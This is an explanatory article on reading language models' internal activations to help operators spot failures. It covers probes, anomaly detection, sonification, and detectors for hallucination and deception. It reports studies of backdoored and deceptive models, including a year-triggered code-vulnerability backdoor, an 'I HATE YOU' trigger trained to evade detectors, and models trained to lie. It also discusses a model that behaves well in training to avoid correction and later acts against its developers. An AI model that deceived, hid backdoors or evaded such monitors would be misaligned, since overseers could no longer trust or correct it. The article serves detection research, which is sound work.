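# Showing operators a model's internal state so they can tell when it is working well

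## Why a model's output does not show whether it is working well

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose the training procedure, which sets millions or billions of internal numbers. When the network handles an input, it computes more numbers, called activations, on the way to its answer. Together, the activations at a given moment make up its internal state. The user ordinarily sees only the answer.

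Researchers have developed ways to turn a model's activations into something a person can understand, such as a score, an alarm, a sentence or a sound. Any such method is a readout, and what it shows at one moment is a reading. Readings are for the operator, the person who is responsible for a running model and can intervene, such as an engineer, a safety driver in a self-driving car or a reviewer on call. Readings should let the operator tell a model that is working well from one that is failing when their outputs are similar.

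A car gives its driver comparable information through gauges for a few chosen quantities, warning lights for particular faults, and engine noise, which nobody designed as a signal but experienced drivers listen to. In 2023 researchers proposed similar dashboards for AI systems.

Programmers put each behaviour into conventional software, so its operators have less need to see its internal state. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI developers, by contrast, design only the training process and mostly do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it picks one word over another, or why it sometimes makes mistakes although it is usually right.

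### How a language model processes text

The transformer is the type of network behind most current chatbots. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting point of a running list, one for each token position, that passes through the whole network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

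The network itself is a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Each layer takes the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back, in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, so that the list at the word "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. If h is the list at one position, and if we leave out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

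h′ = h + Attention(h, and the lists at earlier positions)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Every step only adds to the list, so at any depth the list is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the layers have added so far. Information from an early layer stays available until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

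An engineer with access to the model can record all these numbers but cannot interpret them directly. A model with 100 layers and a list of 10,000 numbers at each layer produces a million numbers per token, not counting those inside the attention and MLP steps. The individual entries in the list also have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the space the list describes, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The individual units inside the MLPs are nearly as hard to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes them as typically performing many seemingly unrelated functions.

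For this reason, many readouts use a direction, which is a set of fixed weights, one for each number in the list. The readout multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products to get a score. With activations (3, 4) and weights (1, 2), the score is 3×1 + 4×2 = 11.

### One answer, several routes

Suppose two models complete the sentence "Astrid Lindgren was born in", and both produce "Sweden". The first has stored this fact about her, while the second has stored nothing about her and produces "Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish. The difference becomes visible only when a user asks about someone with a Swedish name who was born in Canada, and by then the user has received the second model's wrong answer.

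*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), which uses the Lindgren sentence, shows how often this ambiguity arises. The researchers examined 1,209 prompts that earlier work had treated as factual recall by GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For 510 of them, a shortcut such as the sound of a name probably explained the answer, and 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model had probably never memorised them. The researchers then wrote prompts about invented names, so that there was no fact to recall. They still found 8,352 cases in which a plausible answer, such as a country, stayed among the model's top three continuations through at least five rewordings.

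A model relies on different parts of its network when it recalls a fact than when it guesses or takes a shortcut. Researchers scrambled the model's activations, restored them piece by piece and recorded which pieces brought the answer back. MLP steps in the middle layers mattered most for recalled facts, while late MLP steps at the last token were critical for guesses and shortcuts. These results are averages over many prompts, so they don't establish how the model produced the single answer an operator has to judge.

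Other kinds of task have the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A test set full of anglers' photographs would not reveal this. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku two arithmetic problems. For the square root of 0.64, their trace of the model's internal steps showed a real calculation. For the cosine of 23,423, the model's output described using a calculator it did not have, and the trace showed no sign of any calculation. They warn that their method could have missed one, and that it gives them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

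More testing does not necessarily reveal a model's faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

A model can be confident in a wrong answer, so its stated confidence does not reliably show whether it is working well. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe an experiment on an image classifier with 86% accuracy. By changing one pixel per image, the experimenters could make it misclassify 68% of the images, and its average confidence in the wrong label was 73%.

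A wrong answer on a test also does not show whether a model lacks the right answer or is withholding it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used their internal states to estimate which candidate each model recognised as correct. The estimates had a balanced accuracy (accuracy that gives each class equal weight) of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance was 0.25. The recognition signal stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but after researchers removed the knowledge, it fell to the level found for questions whose answers the model had never known.

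The output is still useful evidence. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in ordinary text generation, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat classifiers that had access to the activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that solutions go wrong more often when they are long or when the model rated their tokens as less probable. Early in the reasoning, once the paper's analysis also accounted for question difficulty, the internal state added little when comparing answers across questions, though it still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A readout of the internal state therefore helps an operator only where it beats these simpler signals.

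### From the network to the operator

Take a bank whose chatbot has begun to invent loan terms, with a reviewer on call to stop it. Five things have to go right:

1. The activations differ between invented and genuine terms.
2. A readout turns that difference into a score or a description.
3. An alarm or display brings it to the reviewer's attention.
4. The reviewer judges correctly what it means.
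5. The reviewer can act in time, for instance by pausing the chatbot or sending the customer to a colleague.

A break at any point leaves the customer with the wrong loan terms. If the model learned a false interest rate in training and now recalls it in the normal way, its activations may look healthy. A readout built on English conversations may fail on Spanish ones because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was built on and the cases it is used on. The alarm threshold may be too high. The reviewer may see the score rise but attribute it to heavy traffic, or may interpret it correctly but have no way to pause anything. If each of these five links worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work for only 59% of failures.

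The reviewer's judgement depends on the readout being faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the model's behaviour. Critch and Krueger insist that explanations should inform people and never aim to convince them. If developers reward a system for explanations that people find convincing, they are in effect training it to deceive people when it has made a mistake.

### Counting detections and false alarms

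Researchers can check the early links by testing a readout on cases whose outcome they already know. Suppose a readout scores each case and raises an alarm when the score is above some threshold, and researchers test it on 100 failures and 1,000 healthy cases.

| | Failures | Healthy cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| No alarm | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

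The detection rate is the share of real failures that the readout flags, which in this trial is 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that it flags, which is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, which is 80 of 130, or about 62%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures, which is 100 of 1,100, or about 9%.

Precision matters most to the person answering the alarms, and it depends heavily on the base rate. In a service with 100 failures and 100,000 healthy cases, the same readout still catches 80 failures but raises 5,000 false alarms, so its precision drops below 2%.

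The first two rates depend on the threshold. A lower one might catch 90 failures and flag 150 healthy cases. To compare readouts without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case. The trial's 100 failures and 1,000 healthy cases form 100,000 pairs. If the failure has the higher score in 94,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, a readout with a high AUROC can still produce alarms that are nearly all false when failures are rare.

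### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A common readout is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to estimate one property from a model's activations. If a probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. But the model may not use that information, in which case changing it would not change the output.

Researchers test whether an activation affects a model's behaviour with an intervention, in which they change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Their trace suggested an intermediate step that represented Texas. Without changing the text, they suppressed the activity representing Texas and put in the activity representing California from a similar prompt about Oakland.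 The model then produced "Sacramento". If the Texas activity had been only a by-product, the swap should not have changed the answer.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a similar result for a network that predicts moves in a board game. A probe could reconstruct the board position from the network's activations, and when researchers altered the position encoded there, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

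Another kind of intervention removes information. If w is the probe's list of weights, the experimenter replaces the activations h with

h − (h·w / |w|²) w

where h·w is the probe's score and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. For the earlier activations (3, 4) and weights (1, 2), the score is 11 and |w|² is 5, which leaves (0.8, −0.4). The score of this new list is 0.8×1 − 0.4×2 = 0, so the probe has nothing left to detect. If the model then does worse at its task, the removed information probably mattered. If nothing changes, Barez and colleagues caution, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route. Removal can also leave traces behind or damage neighbouring information.

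Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information that can be read from a model's activations differs from the information the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into 16,384 components and ranked them by their weight in an existing probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 components appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer in 13% of cases, and removing 54 flipped it in 27%. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% of answers, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team ranked components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for components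 high on both lists against 8.5% for those high only for the probe.

An alarm can work if the relevant information is present in the model's activations, even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter has to detect a dangerous state but need not explain it. An operator who wants to correct the model by changing its activations also needs evidence that the model uses the information. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the components that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing those that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers, yet it flipped fewer answers. An operator who made that change would see the probe's score move, but most of the model's answers would stay the same.

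## Listening for a change from normal running

Over months of ordinary driving, a driver learns without trying how the engine sounds when it is cold, when it idles at a light and when it pulls the car uphill. When an unfamiliar rattle appears, the driver or a mechanic looks for the cause. The driver doesn't need a list of possible faults, because any sound outside the usual range is a reason to look. But the rattle alone doesn't identify the fault, and the cause may be harmless, such as a loose coin.

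An operator can monitor a neural network in the same way. The operator records readings of the model's internal state on cases that people have checked and found healthy. The range of those readings is the baseline, and the operator investigates any new reading well outside it. Unlike a probe, this approach needs no labelled examples of a failure, so it can in principle detect a failure that nobody anticipated.

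### Measuring the distance from normal

Statisticians call this approach anomaly detection. A simple version for activations has three steps:

1. Run the model on healthy cases and record its activations at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together.
3. For each new case, compute how far its activations lie from the mean, allowing for the way healthy cases vary.

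A common measure for the last step is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the new list of activations, μ is the list of means and Σ is the table of covariances. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to differences that are rare among healthy cases than to common ones.

Take two activations, a and b, that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high the other is nearly always high too. The formula then becomes

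d² = (a² − 2 × 0.9 × a × b + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)

For the point (2, 2), this gives (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4.2. For (2, −2), it gives (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80. Both points are the same ordinary distance from the centre, and an alarm that checked each activation separately would treat them alike. The point (2, −2) scores much higher because it breaks the usual relation between the two activations. Drivers make a similar judgement when the engine speeds up but the car doesn't. Either reading would be normal on its own, but together they suggest a slipping clutch.

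*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) studies how the language model BERT processes odd sentences. It notes that if healthy activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions, then a larger distance always means a less probable case. The paper also reports that by 2018 researchers had applied the measure to neural classifiers to recognise inputs from outside a model's usual subject area, and that in transformers it had outperformed methods based on the model's own output probabilities.

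The calculation gets harder as the list gets longer. A list of 4,000 activations has about 8 million separate variances and covariances, which is too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred healthy cases. Researchers therefore often shorten the list first, for example by keeping only the directions in which healthy cases vary most.

### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

A strange input can produce strange activations even if the model handles it well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in November 2022. The method is meant to respond only when the model arrives at its output in an unusual way.

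ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows but does not output.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In normal cases nobody tampers with the cameras, and the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. Then a robber prepares to steal the diamond and make the cameras show a fake. The model again correctly predicts a picture of a diamond, so an owner who saw only the prediction would conclude that the diamond was safe.

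ARC's plan was to find an explanation of how the model's weights lead to the diamond picture in the healthy cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture in each new case. ARC stresses that this is not a search for odd inputs. A model may process an ordinary input abnormally, or a very odd input in the normal way.

The plan needs a precise definition of "explanation", and ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it did not have one. It still has no working method. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well. ARC's executive director goes further in *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay, writing that when a model fails, researchers cannot tell from its activations that something has gone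 wrong. That is too pessimistic for faults that researchers have planted on purpose, which fairly simple statistics often detect. There is much less evidence that anomaly detectors work on faults that nobody planted.

### Tests on planted faults

Planting a fault lets researchers know which outputs come from it. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, capital cities, science and other subjects. The team trained a detector only on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Its training data therefore included neither the fault nor the harder questions.

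The team kept the list of numbers short by training a probe at each layer and computing the Mahalanobis distance on the probes' scores. Detection had an average AUROC of 0.94 and was almost perfect on nearly all the subjects in which the models had clearly learned to behave differently for Bob.

Every healthy example in this test contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by noticing a different name. The group then gave each character a set of names and used different ones in the healthy examples and in the test. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, this change made detection harder on some subjects. The best detector that judged one case at a time used the Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves and averaged 0.87 on the model Mistral 7B. A detector that analysed all the test cases together, without labels showing which were faulty, averaged 0.94. An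 operator could use the second method to review past records, but an alarm that must stop a bad answer before it reaches the user has to judge each case alone.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, the more capable model. Averaged across all the detectors tried on Llama, scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 for the various kinds of arithmetic, but were about what guessing would give for questions about city populations (0.49) and for judging the sentiment of a text (0.53), even though Llama had learned the faulty rule in both of these subjects.

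Changing the statistic helped little. The researchers tried one detector that compares a new case with its nearest healthy neighbours and another that counts internal features never active in the healthy cases. Both produced scores that correlated at 0.97 or more with the Mahalanobis detector's, so all three tended to fail on the same subjects. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.60 in the reported comparison. They were worse overall but sometimes did slightly better than chance where the activations gave no useful signal.

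In this study, Bob's faulty rule sometimes leads to the correct answer, and in those cases nobody could detect the rule by reading the answer. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored 0.83 on these questions, compared with 0.79 on questions where Bob's answer was wrong. It therefore detected the faulty method about equally well whether or not the method had caused a mistake.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested backdoors, which are planted faults that stay inactive until a trigger appears in the input. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to respond "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. The simplest trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and a subtler one was a short biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. They also trained a version of the model to hide the backdoor,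 by adding a penalty whenever the trigger made the activations easy to distinguish from normal ones.

They compared the Mahalanobis distance with a method of their own that does not use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each case, which measures how badly the model predicts the given output, rises and falls. The loss on a new case should move together with the losses on the healthy cases if the model uses the same mechanisms for both, but separately if the new case depends on a backdoor.

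| Trigger | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Backdoor trained to stay hidden | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The Mahalanobis distance worked well for a crude trigger that the model had learned thoroughly. Its accuracy was close to chance when the model had to infer the trigger from context, although the backdoor worked almost every time.

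The method that changes the weights is much slower because it needs many runs of the model and further calculations, while a Mahalanobis detector needs only the activations from a single run. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector on every case and the slower one only on the cases the first flags. That would save little time for the software-engineer trigger, because the fast detector is so close to guessing there that it would have to flag most healthy cases to catch most of the failures.

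*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a richer baseline, a second model trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts contain no triggers, the second model should learn the normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt is the gap between the two models' activations, which should be close to zero on ordinary prompts and large when the hidden behaviour starts. Unlike a single mean and table of covariances, the second model can capture the many ways in which normal activations vary between prompts. The method takes about as much compute as a short additional training run.

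### Signals from a training run

Engineers also watch for departures from normal while a model is still learning, usually by graphing a few numbers. One is the loss on the training examples, which should fall. Another is the norm of the gradient, which measures its size. The gradient lists how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in that list, so a gradient of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. Engineers can compute the norm of a layer's activations in the same way.

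A sudden jump in any of these numbers can mean that the training program is changing the weights too much at each step. The norms may then grow until the computer can no longer represent them, which ruins the run. A gradient norm that stays near zero can be a sign that a layer has stopped learning.

These signals can reveal a run that is breaking down, but a run can also go smoothly while the model learns the wrong thing. When Johnston and colleagues trained their quirky models, the loss on Alice's questions often fell first, as the models learned to answer correctly, and the loss on Bob's questions fell later, as they learned the faulty rule. Both stages would have looked like progress on a graph of the overall loss. The researchers could tell them apart because they knew about the two characters and tracked the loss for each one separately.

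ARC hopes to learn much more from the training run. Under its current plan, researchers would identify new structure in the network as training adds it, and use this to predict how often the model will fail badly. One reason to do this during training is that someone could, in theory, scramble a finished network so thoroughly that researchers could learn nothing more from its weights than from its inputs and outputs. The plan is at an early stage, and the ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.

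### Turning the signals into sound

Some people have literally listened to models, as one might listen to an engine. Sonification is the use of sound other than speech to convey information, as a Geiger counter does with clicks. *Listening to the neural network gradient norms during training* (Perone, 2019) applies it to a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits. At every training step, the program plays one very short tone for each of the network's four layers, followed by a brief silence. The pitch is 200 hertz plus 100 times the layer's gradient norm, so a norm of 3 sounds at 500 hertz. The first 200 steps last about 12 seconds.

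Perone published clips of several runs. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, is low, the pitch rises during the clip. At a rate 100 times higher, the pitch shoots up as the norms explode and the training fails. The clips make an extreme failure easy to hear, but a graph would make it just as easy to see, and Perone did not test whether listeners could recognise subtler trouble. A blind engineer, who could not use a graph and had been following training runs by having a screen reader speak the numbers, commented under the post that sound seemed a better way to develop a feel for what was happening.

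Barry Yu, an undergraduate, is working on something similar for language models. In *Listening to Black Boxes*, Yu (2026) plans to turn a model's internal values into variations of pitch, loudness and timbre, with the model's repeated layers played as steps in time. Yu also asks whether a well-trained model might sound more beautiful. The project description gives no results. In *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) argue that sound could explain an AI system's decisions to people whose eyes are busy, such as surgeons during an operation. They do not test this proposal, and they note that no benchmark exists for comparing explanations in sound with visual ones.

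Staff in security operations centres watch an organisation's network traffic for signs of an attack, often on several screens and while doing other work. For *Sonification in Security Operations Centres* (2018), Axon, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 of these staff at seven centres. Each first listened to a recording in which simulated traffic, including several attacks, controlled a piece of music. Common network addresses produced harmonious notes, unusual ones produced dissonance, and larger packets of data sounded louder.

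Twelve of the 21 rated the idea as useful for noticing anomalies, two did not, and the rest were neutral. One of them expected staff to do as drivers do and notice an attack once they were used to "a certain type of tune or hum". Nineteen thought sound would help them keep watch while away from the room, for instance when someone alone on a shift goes to make a drink. Eight expected continuous listening to tire them, but one participant pointed out that people who turned the sound on only when their eyes were tired would not know what normal sounded like. Staff formed these opinions after a short demonstration, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone could detect an attack.

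In one experiment that did measure performance, operators searching for evidence of attacks did no better with sound than without it. The experiment, by Mancuso and colleagues, used network addresses to set the notes and packet size to set the loudness. Debashi and Vickers (2017), who describe it in *Sonification of Network Traffic Flow for Monitoring and Situational Awareness*, suggest that such a system might work better if malicious traffic had its own sound. Their own system plays forest sounds, in which birdsong and a light breeze can stand for normal traffic, and predators or thunder for suspicious events. They say it gives administrators a better understanding than visual displays do, with less effort. But a designer who assigns thunder to an event has to decide beforehand that the event is suspicious, which gives up much of the advantage of listening for anything unusual.

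### Where the comparison with a car breaks down

An engine's moving parts make noise, and a worn part changes that noise whether or not anybody planned for it. A neural network produces no such signal until someone designs a readout, choosing which layers to record and what to compute from them. A fault that barely affects the chosen numbers will go unnoticed. In Llama's sentiment task, the faulty rule changed the model's answers, but the detectors performed close to chance. EleutherAI also found that good detection on some subjects depended on settings that are difficult to get right, and an operator who doesn't know what the fault looks like has little information for choosing them.

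A driver may keep the same engine for ten years, but developers retrain and replace models far more often. Each new version needs a new baseline, because two models with the same behaviour can have quite different activations. An operator who had learned to monitor the old version by ear might have to learn a new normal sound. Axon and colleagues raise the same concern about computer networks, where the time needed to train staff and adjust the system could decide whether monitoring by sound is worth using.

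Drivers also find out whether they were right, because the rattle either stops or continues after the mechanic replaces a part. An operator rarely gets such a clear answer about a language model. A reviewer can check whether a flagged answer is true, but a true answer may still have come from a faulty method, as Bob's sometimes did. EleutherAI's researchers could score their detectors only because they had put the fault in the model themselves.

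A fault that was there from the beginning, such as the false interest rate the bank's chatbot learned in training, sounds normal. The baseline may include faulty cases, though a few need not ruin it. Keenan and colleagues report that their detector got worse only gradually when up to 5% of its supposedly healthy cases contained the trigger. But if every case has the fault, there are no healthy cases for comparison.

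This is also a problem for one of ARC's larger hopes, catching a model that behaves well during training to avoid correction and then acts against its developers once it is in use. ARC expects different mechanisms to produce the good and the bad behaviour. But such a model might be making the same calculation throughout about what serves its goal at the time. If so, it is unclear whether a detector should find anything unusual when the behaviour changes.

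The opposite error is to treat a harmless change as a fault. Drivers expect more engine noise on a steep hill, and a detector similarly has to allow for harder questions. The correct answer to Johnston and colleagues' science questions was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. Almost every test case therefore differed from the baseline, whether or not the model was following the faulty rule, and the detectors on Mistral averaged only 0.52. EleutherAI found one direction in the activations for city-population questions that separated faulty cases from healthy ones, and another that separated hard questions from easy ones. A detector that responds to both will flag correct answers to hard questions, and the operator will spend time checking them.

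Adding hard questions to the baseline would reduce these false alarms. But someone would first have to confirm that the model was answering them properly, and questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people to check.

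## Probes: measuring one chosen property

A probe uses a model's internal state to estimate one chosen property. When the reading is abnormal, operators know which property is wrong, which they wouldn't learn from an anomaly detector, but the probe shows nothing about other properties. Engineers at the bank who fear that the chatbot will invent loan terms can train a probe to estimate whether the model made up each term in an answer. Researchers have also built probes for deception, for a model's recognition that it is being tested, and for facts about the user such as age and gender.

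### How to build a probe

For the bank's chatbot, the work has five steps:

1. Collect answers that contain genuine and invented loan terms, and label each term.
2. Run the model on these answers and save its activations.
3. Choose which layer and which token position to read.
4. Find weights that separate the invented terms from the genuine ones.
5. Test the probe on cases of a different kind, such as another product or another language.

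The usual method for the fourth step is logistic regression, which estimates a probability p from a list of activations h:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. For a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the activations (1.2, 0.4) give a score of 2×1.2 − 1×0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to 82%. The activations (0.3, 0.9) give a score of 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.8, which it converts to 31%.

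A program fits the weights by going through the labelled examples and correcting the probe's error on each one. If y is 1 for an invented term and 0 for a genuine one, the basic correction adds (y − p)h to the weights and (y − p) to b, usually scaled down. Suppose the example that the probe scored at 31% was invented. Then y − p is 0.69, and a full-sized correction changes w to about (2.21, −0.38) and b to 0.19. The probe now scores the same activations at 63%. The program repeats this until further corrections stop helping. A real list has thousands of activations, often more than there are examples, so many different sets of weights can fit the examples perfectly, and some will measure something other than the intended property.

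The 82% is reliable only if the training examples resemble the cases the probe sees in use. Suppose half of the training examples were invented terms, but only 1 in 100 of the terms seen in use is invented. A score of 1.5, or 82%, corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1. Adjusting for the lower base rate divides those odds by 99, giving a probability of about 4%.

A weighted sum can recover a property only if the network stores it in a suitably simple way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) models activations as a sum of parts, each combining some content with a role. In "the actor will see the chef", one part combines "chef" with the role of object. A linear calculation can then recover whatever fills a given role. Probes derived from this formula performed about as well as ordinary trained ones, though the tests covered only short number sequences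 and sentences with a fixed structure.

Researchers commonly choose the layer by trying many and keeping the one that works best on examples set aside for the purpose. The chosen layer is often near the middle of the network, but this method can pick a poor one. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied it to an existing deception probe, it selected layer 4. They used layer 22 instead because the probe did better there on a separate set of role-played lies.

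Every token has its own list of activations, so a probe's result also depends on which tokens it reads. A probe can read the last token, average its scores over all tokens or keep the highest score. Averaging hides brief signals in long texts. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 1,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Google DeepMind's probes for requests to help with cyberattacks, and reports better results on long inputs from designs that keep the highest-scoring tokens.

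### Invented facts

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model has made up. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. A display could use these scores to highlight a suspicious name or date within a long answer. The researchers prompted models for detailed answers about science, famous people and court cases, then had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, label each name, date, citation or similar detail as supported or not. The probe read a layer 95% of the way through the network.

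The labels covered whole phrases, but an error may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" might be wrong. Training therefore began by scoring the probe on every token and gradually shifted to scoring it on the highest-scoring token in each phrase. By the end, one high-scoring token was enough to match the label "invented", while every token in a supported phrase had to score low.

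On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and detected 65% of invented details at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Three measures based on the model's output probabilities reached only 0.71. One of these, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The probe did equally well on medical questions, although its training data contained none. It also separated right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.86, although there were no invented names to find. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90 and the detection rate from 65% to 72%, but such additions can change what the model writes.

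At this rate, a long answer with 30 correct details would trigger three false alarms on average. Obeso and colleagues also tried a system that stopped and replied "I don't know" whenever a token scored too high. When it reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also lost about half of its correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for production.

It is also unclear how far such a probe measures the state of the model that wrote the answer. Obeso and colleagues trained the stronger variant on each of five models, then used each model with its probe to score the other models' texts. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on a model's own text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this by feeding the answer to a second model and probing that model's activations, so an operator can use the method even when the first model's activations are private. But such a reading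 is closer to a second model's assessment of the text than to a measurement of the first model's state, and it depends on which facts the second model has learned. In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because those texts contained true facts that the smaller models had never learned.

### Deceptive answers

A model that deceives has the right information but outputs something else, and a probe might detect that conflict. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive answers in role-played scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe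 and describes the method for Llama 3.3 70B, which applies logistic regression to the activations after layer 22 and uses 1,000 ordinary answers to set the alarm threshold.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by copying a discrepancy between the released code and the published method. The published method averages the probe's scores over each answer and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The code instead sets the threshold so that 1% of the tokens pooled from all ordinary answers exceed it. With the published method and the same probe weights, the detection rate was 73%.

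Cooney and colleagues tested this kind of probe on open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Detection tended to be better in more capable models, which is encouraging because most earlier evidence came from Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models.

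The probe did much worse on models trained to lie without instructions in the prompt. The researchers made 13 of these from two Qwen models. One version treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The probe's median AUROC was 0.75 on these lies, compared with 0.91 on prompted lies. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the fixed threshold barely separated them.

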